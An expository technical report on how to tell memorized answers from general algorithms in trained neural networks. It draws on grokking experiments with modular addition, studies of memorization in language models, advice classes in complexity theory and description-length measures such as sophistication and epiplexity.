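# Separating Memorized Advice from General Algorithms in Trained Neural Networks

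## What it means for a network to look up an answer or compute it

A neural network can give a right answer for two different reasons. It may have stored the answer to that particular input during training, so that it effectively looks the answer up. Or it may have learned a procedure that computes the answer and would also work on inputs it has never seen. Researchers usually call the first memorization and the second generalization. The two are hard to tell apart from the network's inputs and outputs alone, and people use the word "memorization" for at least four different things.

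A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights are the adjustable numbers used in those operations, and they store everything the network retains from training. A small network has thousands of weights, while a large language model, which predicts the next piece of a text, has billions.

Training sets the weights. A program runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. It repeats this many thousands of times. The error depends only on the network's outputs, so weights that store a list of answers can score as well as weights that compute them.

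Held-out data are examples that the experimenter keeps out of training and uses only for testing. The split is usually random, so held-out examples are similar to the training examples, but the network has not seen them. Out-of-distribution inputs differ in kind from the training examples. For example, they may be longer numbers or come from a region of the problem that the training examples did not cover. A network can answer every held-out example correctly and still do poorly on out-of-distribution inputs.

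A lookup table lists the answer for each input separately, with no rule connecting the entries. A stored answer is an output the network gives because training fixed it for that input. A general algorithm is one procedure that gives correct outputs across a class of inputs, including inputs the network never trained on.

### Addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 adds two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 60 + 58 gives 5, as on a clock with 113 hours. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small networks on this task and worked out the algorithm they learned, which turns addition into rotation about a circle.

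There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers, and each has one of 113 possible answers. If the answers are equally likely, each takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits to specify. A full table takes about 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes, if one treats the entries as unrelated. The rule, `(a + b) % 113`, takes thirteen characters of code, or about a hundred bits. The gap widens as the modulus grows. With a modulus of 1,009, the table takes about ten million bits, while the rule is one character longer.

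The network that Nanda and colleagues examined has enough weights that it could store the full table. Going by its dimensions, it has roughly 227,000, which is more than two for every bit of the table. The input format does not reveal the rule, because each number arrives as a separate symbol, with nothing to show that 57 is next to 56. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), who introduced experiments of this type in *Grokking*, compared the task to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku puzzle.

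Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830 of them, and tested on the other 8,940 or so. After such training, one network might hold a list of the 3,830 sums it has seen and output an arbitrary number for anything else, while another might add. Both would answer every training pair correctly, so testing them on those pairs could not distinguish them. On held-out pairs, the first network would be right about once in 113 tries and the second would always be right. The chance of arbitrary guesses being right on all of 100 chosen held-out pairs is about 1 in 10²⁰⁵.

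Both conditions can occur within a single training run. In experiments by Nanda and colleagues, training accuracy quickly reached 100% while accuracy on held-out pairs stayed low. Held-out accuracy climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Training accuracy was 100% both before and after this climb, so the change could not be seen from training accuracy alone. Power and colleagues named this delayed success grokking. On division modulo 97, with half the table for training, their network fitted the training pairs in under a thousand steps but took close to a million to do as well on the rest. The experiment takes little computing time to repeat. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) reports a run on the modulo-113 task that took 3.7 minutes on one graphics processor.

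A network may not learn a rule even when a short one exists. Power and colleagues also tried the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which, like addition, can be written in one line of code. Their networks in effect memorized the training pairs and did not generalize within the 100,000 steps allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

Held-out pairs are a much better test than training pairs, but the result depends heavily on which pairs are held out. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on addition modulo 113. When trained on a random 70% of the pairs, it answered every held-out pair correctly. They then removed a square of 441 neighbouring pairs from the middle of the table and trained on the rest, over 95% of the data. This time the model did well near the edges of the square and failed in its interior. Small networks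 of the grokking type showed the same pattern on addition modulo 59. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on similar training cases and have not learned the rule. That is a fair reading of the networks trained without the square, but their failure does not show how the separate networks trained on a random split work. It does show that success on random held-out pairs is weaker evidence for a general algorithm than it looks, because each of those pairs is surrounded by training pairs.

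### Four things called memorization

A language model looks up an answer in the most literal sense when it is given the opening of a passage from its training text and continues it word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. It gave each model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a book and computed the probability that the model would produce exactly the next 50. An extraction counted as successful if that probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because the model must give the right token a probability of about 87% on average across all 50. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B reproduces nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its first few words.

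However, a capable model can produce predictable text without having stored it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training passages with matched passages that the model cannot have seen. On Wikipedia, the model OLMo 2 32B reproduced unseen ten-token continuations about 24% as often as ones from its training data. The paper also repeats a published procedure that searches for a short prompt to elicit a given quotation. The procedure worked as well for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model's training, as for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. As with the held-out sums, success on something unseen cannot come from storage.

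A network can also memorize an arbitrary label. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, trained an image classifier after giving 10% of the photographs random labels. Nothing in these photographs indicates their labels, so the classifier can get them right only by luck or by storing the label for each photograph. This is the clearest of the four senses, because random labeling ensures that there is no rule to learn. The classifier was right on 68.7% of new photographs, compared with 77.2% for one trained on clean labels, though it also had fewer correct labels to learn from.

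*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) turned this set-up into a mathematical model. Most training examples follow a rule, and the remaining fraction ε have labels chosen by coin toss. The network has no way to tell which are which, but the experimenter can measure its accuracy separately on the random labels it trained on and on new inputs where the rule applies. Random labels match a rule with two possible outputs half the time, so a network that had learned only the rule would still get half of them right. Accuracy above half on these labels shows that the network has stored some of them.

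In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowing a fact, such as that Paris is France's capital, from memorizing the exact sentence that states it. They trained models on invented biographies in which each person had six randomly chosen attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. For every person, they kept some sentence patterns out of training and tested the model on those. A model that names the right birthplace in an unfamiliar wording cannot be reciting a sentence, so it must have stored the link between the person and the place.

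Such knowledge helps a model answer reworded questions about the same person, but not questions about other people. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind gives the example that knowing LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers is little help in saying which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. In this report's terms, a known fact is still a stored answer, even though many different questions can retrieve it. *FictionalQA* (2025) also separates factual from verbatim memorization, and adds a stylistic type, in which a model reproduces a text's formatting and characteristic phrases with different content. Models often pick up facts and styles without being able to recite any document that contained them.

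Finally, a network may store a result that it worked out at length during training and would otherwise have to work out again. Here a rule for the answer does exist, but storing the answer saves computation. This is an old idea in programming. Popplestone (1998), in *'Memo' Functions and Machine Learning*, summarizes a 1968 article in which Donald Michie proposed giving every function a "rule part", which computes, and a "rote part", which is a lookup table. Each time the rule produced a value, the machine would add it to the table, and later calls could use either part or a blend of the two. Michie insisted that the function is the same whichever way the machine evaluates it. This is also why correct answers alone do not reveal which method the machine used.

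All 12,769 entries of the addition table are precomputed results in this sense. Michie's machine filled its table using the rule, so it could always fall back on the rule. A trained network, however, gets its entries from the training data and may store them without containing any rule. Complexity theory has a related formal concept called advice, which is stored information that may depend only on the length of the input.

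### Between a table and an algorithm

In one sense, every network with a finite set of possible inputs is a lookup table. The Google DeepMind team points out that one can list what each neuron outputs on each input and treat the network's output as a sum of these lists. This description is exact both for a network that adds and for one that has memorized, but the network that adds also has a much shorter description. The team uses the term "pure memorization" only where no feature shared by many inputs helps find the answer.

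The addition table shows that the change from lookup to computation is gradual. Suppose a network stores sums but treats a + b and b + a as the same question. It now needs 6,441 entries instead of 12,769, or about 44,000 bits. If it trains on a random 30% of the pairs, it will get about 31% of the held-out pairs right without being able to add, because it has often seen the reversed pair. If the network can do ordinary addition but has to look up what each total becomes modulo 113, it needs only 225 entries, one for each possible total, or about 1,500 bits. If it can also subtract 113 from any total of 113 or more, it needs no table. Each step replaces entries with a rule, and any choice of the step where lookup becomes computation would be arbitrary.

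Experiments indicate that the first of these shortcuts matters. Power and colleagues found that networks tended to need less training data to learn operations in which the order of the numbers doesn't matter than closely related ones in which it does. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses only the 6,328 pairs in which a is greater than b, so no held-out pair appears in reverse order in the training set.

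Language has many cases that fall between looking up an answer and computing it. Adding "s" gives the plural of most English nouns, but a speaker has to memorize exceptions such as "children". The Google DeepMind team calls this "memorisation with rules of thumb". Farné and colleagues make the same point with verbs, since one network has to handle both regular forms such as "jumped" and irregular ones such as "went".

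Arithmetic in language models is another intermediate case. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and found neurons that each act as a heuristic, a narrow rule that is right on some inputs and contributes to the answer. One neuron, for example, responds when the result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Many such neurons together favour 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and count it as neither memorization nor a robust algorithm. Each heuristic covers many problems, unlike a table entry, but no single procedure leads from the question to the answer.

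Algorithms usually contain a small table of remembered facts. Someone who adds 42 and 57 digit by digit has to remember that 2 + 7 is 9 and 4 + 5 is 9. Hu and colleagues call these remembered pieces "unit rules", and they count a model as following a rule if the unit rules it needs are finite in number and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover them. The criterion works well for adding numbers of any length, which takes only a hundred single-digit sums and a way to handle carries. It is less useful for addition modulo 113, because a training set of reasonable size could contain all 12,769 sums, so a model that only stores them in a table might count as following a rule.

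The distinction matters most for predicting what a network will do on an input nobody has tried. A stored answer gives no guidance on inputs it does not cover, where the network can at best fall back on how common each answer is in general. It may still answer with confidence. Zucchet and colleagues found that their models began making overconfident predictions about people they had never seen as soon as they acquired facts about particular people. A general algorithm also applies to untried inputs, so an observer can learn a lot about the rest of the class from a modest number of well-chosen tests. But the network may also apply the algorithm to a task it does not fit. A network that has learned to add modulo 113 will answer 5 to 60 + 58. If someone uses it for ordinary sums, it will be right on 6,441 of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 and exactly 113 too low on the other 6,328.

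## Weights as advice in complexity theory

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, including time, memory and advice. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton introduced the standard notation for advice in 1980. A machine receives its advice without having to compute it, but the advice can depend only on the length of the input, not on the input itself. The weights of a trained network are similar in that training produces them once, with a great deal of computation, and the network then uses the same weights for every input. The comparison yields exact theorems about how much stored information can add to a computation, but it leaves open whether that information is a table or an algorithm.

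### Turing machines, advice and Boolean circuits

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a program, is a finite set of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape, one square at a time. Complexity theorists mostly study decision problems, which ask a yes-or-no question about a string of bits. The class P contains the decision problems that some Turing machine solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n. This kind of computation is called uniform because the same set of rules handles inputs of every length.

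A Turing machine with advice has a second tape, which already holds a string aₙ when the machine starts on an n-bit input. All 2ⁿ inputs of length n share this string. The computation is called non-uniform because the string for length n + 1 can be unrelated to aₙ. There need not be an algorithm that computes aₙ from n. *Non-Uniform Computation*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, defines P/poly as the problems that such machines decide in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length.

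Without a limit on its length, advice could list the answer for every input of length n. That table would have 2ⁿ entries, and a machine with enough time to read it could solve any decision problem. For n = 100 the table has about 10³⁰ entries, while advice of length n³ has only a million bits.

P/poly can also be described using Boolean circuits instead of Turing machines. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates, and its size is the number of gates. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so deciding a problem requires a family of circuits, one for each length. The problems in P/poly are exactly those that families of polynomial-size circuits can decide, and the Waterloo notes prove this in two steps.

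Suppose first that a machine with advice decides the problem in t steps, using s squares of tape. Its computation can be written as a grid whose first row is the initial contents of the tape, with a new row added below after each step. Each square's contents depend only on that square and its two neighbours in the row above, so a constant number of gates can compute them. The whole grid takes on the order of s × t gates, which is polynomial. The advice bits go into the first row as constants.

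For the other direction, take a family of polynomial-size Boolean circuits and let aₙ be a description of the circuit for inputs of length n. The description lists each gate's type and which gates feed it, which takes on the order of T log T bits for T gates. This advice is a program rather than a set of answers, and a single Turing machine can run it for any n by evaluating the gates in order and outputting the value of the last one.

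### One bit of advice for an undecidable problem

No Turing machine can decide, for every program, whether the program eventually halts. MIT's *A Note on the Non-Uniform Model of Computation* shows how a machine with advice can decide a version of this problem. Each number n, written in binary, is read as the description of a program together with its input. The string of n ones is a "yes" exactly when that program halts, and every other string is a "no". Only one string of each length is in doubt, so one bit of advice per length is enough. The machine outputs that bit if its input is all ones and answers "no" otherwise.

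The advice bit for each input length is purely a stored answer. The power comes from the infinite sequence of these bits, which no program can generate. An ordinary program could contain the million bits needed for lengths up to a million.

Advice can also be a list of random strings that makes an existing algorithm reliable, even though the list contains neither answers nor any part of the algorithm. If a randomized algorithm is right at least two-thirds of the time on every input, it can be run once with each of several independent random strings, and the majority answer taken. With enough strings, in number proportional to the input length n, the chance of error on any one input falls below e⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs of length n, so the chance that a random list fails on at least one of them is below (2/e)ⁿ, which is about one in 20 trillion for n = 100. Some list must therefore work for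 all inputs of length n, and the machine can take that list as advice.

Cryptographers care about advice because attackers can compute things ahead of time. MIT's note gives the example of discrete logarithms, where the attacker must recover x from gˣ. One long computation on a group makes every later problem in that group easy, and attackers have exploited this against a common method of exchanging keys. They keep a precomputed result, which doesn't solve any single problem by itself.

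### Logarithmic and polynomial advice

Advice of c log₂ n bits can take only about n^c different values, compared with 2ⁿ for advice of n bits. The shorter advice can therefore hold a count or a position in a list, but not a program that grows with n.

The halting problem shows that advice can save time as well as supply information, so a measure of advice has to count both. Suppose a machine has to know which of the first n programs halt. The full list takes n bits, but the number of programs that halt takes only about log₂ n bits. The machine can recover the list from that number by running all n programs in parallel until that many have stopped, since the rest never will. However, there is no computable limit on how long this may take, whereas a machine given the full list can answer at once.

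Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997), in *Computational Power of Neural Networks*, define short advice more strictly than usual by requiring the advice for length n to work for every shorter input too. This makes no difference for polynomial advice, because joining the strings for all lengths up to n still gives a string of polynomial length. But joining even one bit per length gives n bits, which exceeds any logarithmic limit. The stricter rule suits neural networks because one set of weights has to serve inputs of every length.

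### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds its neurons' outputs back in as inputs, so a fixed number of neurons can run for as many steps as the input requires. In the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied recurrent networks in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. They found that the computational power of these networks depends on the type of numbers used as weights. With integer weights, the networks are equivalent to finite automata, which are machines with a fixed amount of memory. With rational weights, they are equivalent to Turing machines. With arbitrary real weights, they decide exactly the languages in P/poly in polynomial time.

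The last result holds because the infinitely many digits of a real number can store an infinite sequence of advice. The construction encodes each 0 of the advice as the digit 1 in base 4 and each 1 as the digit 3. The advice 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.133 in base 4, or 31/64. Multiplying by 4 gives 1.9375, whose whole part, 1, stands for the first bit, 0. Removing the whole part and multiplying by 4 again gives 3.75, whose whole part, 3, stands for the next bit, 1. The absence of the digits 0 and 2 leaves gaps between the possible values, so simple neurons can tell them apart. One such weight is enough, and the rest can be rational.

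Conversely, a network that runs for polynomial time cannot use more than polynomial advice. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that only the first O(T) digits of each weight can affect the result in T steps.

Balcázar and colleagues characterized the cases between rational and arbitrary real weights. They measured a weight by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, within a time limit. A weight has complexity f(n) if a machine can recover its first n digits in polynomial time from f(n) bits. They proved that networks whose weights have a given complexity decide the same problems in polynomial time as Turing machines with that amount of advice.

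| Weights | What the network decides in polynomial time |
|---|---|
| Integers | Problems that need only a fixed amount of memory |
| Rational numbers | P |
| Real numbers of logarithmic complexity | P/log |
| Real numbers that some program can compute, however slowly | The decidable problems in P/poly |
| Any real numbers | P/poly |

There are infinitely many levels between P and P/poly. For instance, a network with weights of complexity (log n)² can decide problems that a network with weights of complexity log n cannot.

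The row on computable numbers matters most for the distinction between lookup and computation. A short program can generate all the digits of such a weight, so the weight contains very little information. Yet the weight can let the network solve problems outside P, because it stores digits already computed, which the program may need far longer than polynomial time to produce.

*Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cabessa and Strozecki, 2023) gives a general way to construct such hierarchies and extends them to two other kinds of network. If the weights change during the computation, the levels again lie between P and P/poly. If the network has rational weights but makes random choices with real-valued probabilities, the levels stop at logarithmic advice. This is because estimating a probability to k binary digits takes on the order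 of 4ᵏ random choices, so polynomially many choices reveal only a logarithmic number of digits.

No physical network has infinitely precise weights, and Cabessa and Strozecki point to earlier results in which analog noise reduces these networks to the power of finite automata or less. Even with finite precision, counting only neurons can understate a network's size. In *Deep Neural Networks*, He and Papakonstantinou (2022) computed any yes-or-no function of n bits with on the order of 2^(n/2) neurons by packing its complete answer table into very large weights. Almost all such functions require about 2ⁿ/n gates in a Boolean circuit. For n = 40, ignoring constant factors, the network needs about a million neurons and the circuit about 27 billion gates. This advantage disappears once the bits in the weights count towards the network's size. He and Papakonstantinou also report knowing of no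 learning algorithm that exploits the extra precision.

### Transformers and written-out reasoning

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between positions in the text, and the layer then updates the numbers at each position. Because the number of layers does not grow with the length of the text, theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits of constant depth, where depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output.

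TC0 is the class of problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size Boolean circuits with threshold gates can decide. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. Without threshold gates, the class is AC0, which is provably smaller because AC0 circuits cannot tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer whose internal numbers have on the order of log n bits, where n is the input length, can decide only problems in TC0. Most operations inside a layer take just a few such numbers. A function of c log₂ n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a depth-3 Boolean circuit can encode the output for each one. Only the sum over all positions in attention needs threshold gates. The number of layers is fixed, so the total depth stays constant. The proof replaces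 every small operation with a lookup table, however the network computes it.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved this for uniform TC0, in which one machine with little memory generates the Boolean circuits for all input lengths. The non-uniform version contains undecidable problems, by the one-bit trick, so it is a poor guide to what a real program can do. If TC0 is smaller than P, as most theorists believe, their result implies that a transformer that answers immediately cannot solve systems of linear equations exactly at every size, although it might solve small ones.

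A model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, because each new token passes through all the layers again and can build on the earlier ones. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with T written steps can simulate any Boolean circuit with T gates. Each step in the construction computes one gate. The weights that encode positions in the text store the type of the next gate and the indices of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two values, the rest of the layer computes the gate, and the model writes the result as the next token.

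With polynomially many steps, such transformers decide exactly the languages in P/poly if their weights can differ freely between input lengths. They decide exactly those in P if a single Turing machine must generate the weights for every length in polynomial time. A logarithmic number of steps adds no computational power, because there are only polynomially many possible sequences of that many tokens, and a constant-depth Boolean circuit can check them all in parallel.

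How much power written steps add depends partly on whether TC0 equals P, which Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) list as an open question in their survey of these results, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The gain from written steps is proven only for transformers whose numbers have a constant number of bits, which stay within AC0 without those steps.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues also trained transformers to combine a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, a task that theorists believe lies outside TC0. Shallow transformers that had to answer immediately were right about 20% of the time, which is chance level, while those that wrote out intermediate steps solved the task. The researchers had designed these steps by hand and put them in the training data, so the experiment shows that training can use a supplied procedure but doesn't test whether it would discover one.

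### Fortnow's argument

Complexity theorists long regarded non-uniformity as a technicality, since programmers rarely use it. In *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), Lance Fortnow points out that the standard method for finding shortest paths is the same for twenty nodes as for twenty million. He thinks neural networks have made non-uniformity more than a technicality. His *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025) describes learned weights as non-uniform Boolean circuits that change whenever a company trains a new model. Fortnow uses TC0 as a rough model of a network and notes how little anyone can prove about non-uniform TC0. Nobody has ruled out that it contains every problem in NEXP, a class far larger than P.

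In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) treats a trained model as a P/poly computation that gives the probability of each next token. A network of about a hundred layers is too shallow for many polynomial-time computations, but it can compensate by writing out its reasoning or by writing and running code. Fortnow gives three reasons for regarding the weights as advice.

One is running time. A trained model answers in seconds or minutes, while training takes months and hundreds of trillions of tokens, so nobody could repeat it for every question. Another is data, since the weights are a lossy compression of the training text. Finally, he points to capabilities. With more training, models reason better and make up fewer things, so new weights change how the model computes as well as the information it stores. He says this last point is harder to capture mathematically.

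Of the reasons for treating weights as advice, data fits the formal definition best. A machine that could compute its advice in polynomial time from the input length n alone would not need the advice. Fortnow concedes that training is usually a uniform procedure, and he regards its running time as polynomial, though a much larger polynomial than the time needed to answer a question. Long training alone would therefore not take a network outside P, since it would only move the work earlier. But no program can derive facts about the world, such as who plays for which team, from the length of a prompt.

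Fortnow also compares the number of weights with the input length. The largest models have about a trillion weights and a context window (the longest text they can take in at once) of about a million tokens. If the context window is the input length, he says, the number of weights is between the square and the cube of that length, "like polynomial advice".

That is far too little for a complete table. Merrill and Sabharwal give 30,000 as a typical number of distinct tokens, which allows 27 trillion possible three-token prompts, or 27 for every weight. A model that responds sensibly to long prompts must therefore treat many of them alike, though it could still store a partial table of the prompts people actually use.

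The word "polynomial" is less informative in the comparison, because a single pair of numbers cannot show whether growth is polynomial or exponential. When n is a million, a trillion is n^2, but it is also about 2^(n/25,000), which grows exponentially. Fortnow urges caution about non-uniformity at a fixed length. When a reader of his blog asked why he assumes constant depth although newer models have more layers, he replied that it is hard to match asymptotic theory to real systems.

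### What the comparison leaves open

Advice can be a list of answers, but it can also be the answer to a halting question, a list of lucky random strings or the description of a Boolean circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal make the same point about transformers. They define "advice transformers", which receive a polynomial amount of extra text that depends only on the input length. In their construction, this text describes a constant-depth Boolean circuit, which the transformer evaluates on the input. They describe the advice as "how" to solve the problem. Calling a network's weights advice therefore does not imply that the network has memorized anything.

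In the addition task from the previous section, the 87,000-bit table and the hundred-bit rule would both count as advice. A polynomial limit on advice length distinguishes them only as the problem grows. If the modulus has n bits, a full table has an entry for each pair of numbers, or about 4ⁿ entries of n bits each. For large n, the table exceeds any polynomial limit, while the rule stays short apart from the modulus itself. But the experiment used only modulus 113, and at that size the network had room for either the table or the rule.

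For inputs of one fixed length, there is no formal difference between uniform and non-uniform computation. There are finitely many such inputs, so a single program can store all the answers and look them up in constant time. Allowing longer inputs does not create a difference for a real model if it uses the same finite weights at every length, as in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey. The weights are then a fixed amount of information, and Cabessa and Strozecki observe that a machine's program can absorb any advice that stays below a fixed size. On this reading, every real model is uniform, including one that has memorized everything it gets right.

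Alternatively, one can treat the model as one member of a family with a different network for each input length. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) defines such a family as uniform if one Turing machine with limited resources can generate all its members. But no company has built the rest of the family, so nobody can say whether it meets this condition. For this reason, Li and colleagues call it "kind of ill-defined" to ask whether separate transformers for each length are practical. Researchers can still test whether a network trained on short inputs also works on longer ones, which is the nearest experimental counterpart of uniformity. Kolmogorov complexity, unlike advice classes, applies to a single finite object, so it can measure structure in one network.

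These theorems also concern what some setting of the weights could do, and training may never find that setting. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) is one attempt to prove results about training itself. Fortnow illustrates the gap between what weights could do and what training can find with a cipher such as AES, which scrambles messages with a secret key. In his example, a model is trained on scrambled messages, each followed by the original, all with the same key. A model with the key in its weights could unscramble every new message. A 128-bit key would fit into eight 16-bit weights, but a training method that could efficiently find it from the examples would have broken the cipher.

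## Splitting a network's description into structure and detail

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. The addition table modulo 113 has low complexity, because a short program prints all 12,769 entries. Most strings have no such program, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. Theorists call a string random if no much shorter program prints it, however the string was produced.

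K(x) is a single number that combines an object's rules with its arbitrary details. To tell a stored list from a procedure, we have to divide the description into parts.

### Two-part codes

A two-part code first describes a model of the data and then supplies whatever the model leaves open. The minimum description length principle selects the model H that makes the total as short as possible:

`L(H) − log₂ P(x | H)`

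L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and the second term is the number of bits needed to write down the data x once the model is known. An entry takes one bit if the model gives it a probability of one half, and no bits if the model predicts it with certainty.

Suppose someone replaces 128 randomly chosen entries of the addition table, about 1% of them, with random wrong answers. Writing out the damaged table takes about 87,000 bits. A two-part code can instead use the rule `(a + b) % 113`, which takes about a hundred bits, and give the rule's answer a probability of 99%. Each entry that follows the rule then takes 0.0145 bits, and each exception takes about 13.5. The data part takes about 1,900 bits, nearly all for the exceptions, and the whole description takes about 2,000.

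Now suppose the altered entries have a pattern, and every sum whose first number is 7 gives 0. Listing these 112 changes as separate exceptions would take about 1,500 bits. Adding `0 if a == 7 else` to the rule takes about 140, so the shortest description includes the pattern in the model. If every entry is random instead, no rule saves more bits than it takes to write. The best model then assigns every answer equal probability, and the data part takes the full 87,000 bits.

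The same calculation applies to facts. If an entry takes 50 bits to store in the model and saves 5 bits each time the fact comes up, storing it shortens the total description once the fact has come up more than ten times. The model part of a two-part code can therefore contain stored answers as well as rules, as long as the answers come up often enough in the data.

### Sophistication

The sophistication of a string is the length of the part of its description that captures structure. Moshe Koppel introduced the term in the late 1980s. In a passage that *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) reproduces, he asks how much planning must have gone into generating the string. One common definition uses sets as models. The sophistication of x is the smallest K(S) of any set S in which x is a typical member, meaning that

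`K(x | S) > log₂ |S| − c`

for a small constant c. Picking one member out of S by its position in a list takes log₂ |S| bits, so the condition says that no description of x within S is much shorter than that. Whatever regularity x has, S already captures it.

*Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* uses the example of a string described by its number of ones. Suppose a string has 1,000 bits, of which 100 are ones in no particular order. Giving the length and the number of ones takes about 20 bits. Identifying the string among all those of that length with 100 ones takes another 464. The string's complexity is therefore close to 500 bits, but its sophistication is at most about 20.

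For a completely random string, S is the set of all strings of that length. Describing this set takes very few bits, but picking the string out of it takes as many bits as the string has. The string's complexity is therefore as high as possible, and its sophistication is close to zero.

A network that has memorized random labels also has low sophistication. Its weights must contain all the labels, but the list has no structure beyond being a list of labels. The addition rule has low sophistication too, because the whole rule is short. High sophistication requires a long description that is not random, as one might expect for the grammar and common facts of a language. Sophistication alone therefore cannot identify algorithms, but together with complexity it separates random tables from short rules.

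Neither quantity is computable, and nobody can prove that a particular string has high sophistication, even though such strings exist. Chaitin's incompleteness theorem implies that a given formal system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above some limit, often only a few thousand bits. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the same limit applies to proofs of high sophistication.

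### Adding a limit on computing time

Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on how long a program runs. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from a random one. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million, the complexity of the output is at most a few hundred bits plus the length of the generator. But anyone who lacks both the seed and the time to try all 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds can do no better than treat the million bits as random.

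Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity to take this into account. They consider only programs P that can compute the probability of any dataset, and also produce samples, within a time limit T. Among these they choose the program P* with the shortest expected two-part code for data X:

`P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }`

The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*, and it measures the structure that an observer with limited computing time can use. The time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the expected number of additional bits needed to encode X given P*, and it measures what looks random to that observer.

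The requirement to compute probabilities matters because the generator is short and fast, so limiting only the running time in the definition of Kolmogorov complexity would still make its output look simple. Assigning the output a high probability would require recognizing that it came from some seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to polynomial time, the output has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that the epiplexity of some data grows without limit as the data get larger, although the guaranteed growth is only logarithmic.

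A time limit can also make the useful description longer. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules determine how a grid of cells changes at each step. An observer without enough time to apply the rules for thousands of steps may do better with a much longer description, such as a catalogue of the moving shapes that appear on the grid and what happens when they collide.

### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

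Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues restrict the search to neural networks. They count the bits needed to reproduce a network's training, because counting the bits in its weight file would greatly exaggerate how much a large network has learned from little data.

Their simpler method is prequential coding. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the first token of the training data using log₂ 1/p bits, where p is the probability the network assigned to it, and both then train their networks on that token. After they repeat this for every token, the receiver has both the data and the trained network, although the sender never transmitted a weight. Subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the same data with the final network gives an estimate of the bits needed to describe the network alone. On a graph of the loss, which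 is the average number of bits per token, this is the area between the curve and its final level. Random data leave the curve flat and very simple data make it drop at once, so both give a small area.

The subtraction is a heuristic, since the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound. The more rigorous method, requential coding, trains a student network on tokens generated by a teacher network. At each step, the sender uses only enough bits to encode the difference between their predictions, which gives an explicit code for the student. This method usually takes 2 to 10 times as long. Its estimates are typically several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

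Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on cellular automata, in which a row of cells changes at each step by a fixed rule about neighbouring cells. They trained language models to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces periodic patterns, which the models soon predicted almost perfectly, so the data had little epiplexity or entropy. The models made no progress on rule 30, so its data had maximal entropy and no measurable epiplexity. On rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, which gave high epiplexity. The three rules are about equally short, so their Kolmogorov complexity would not have predicted the difference.

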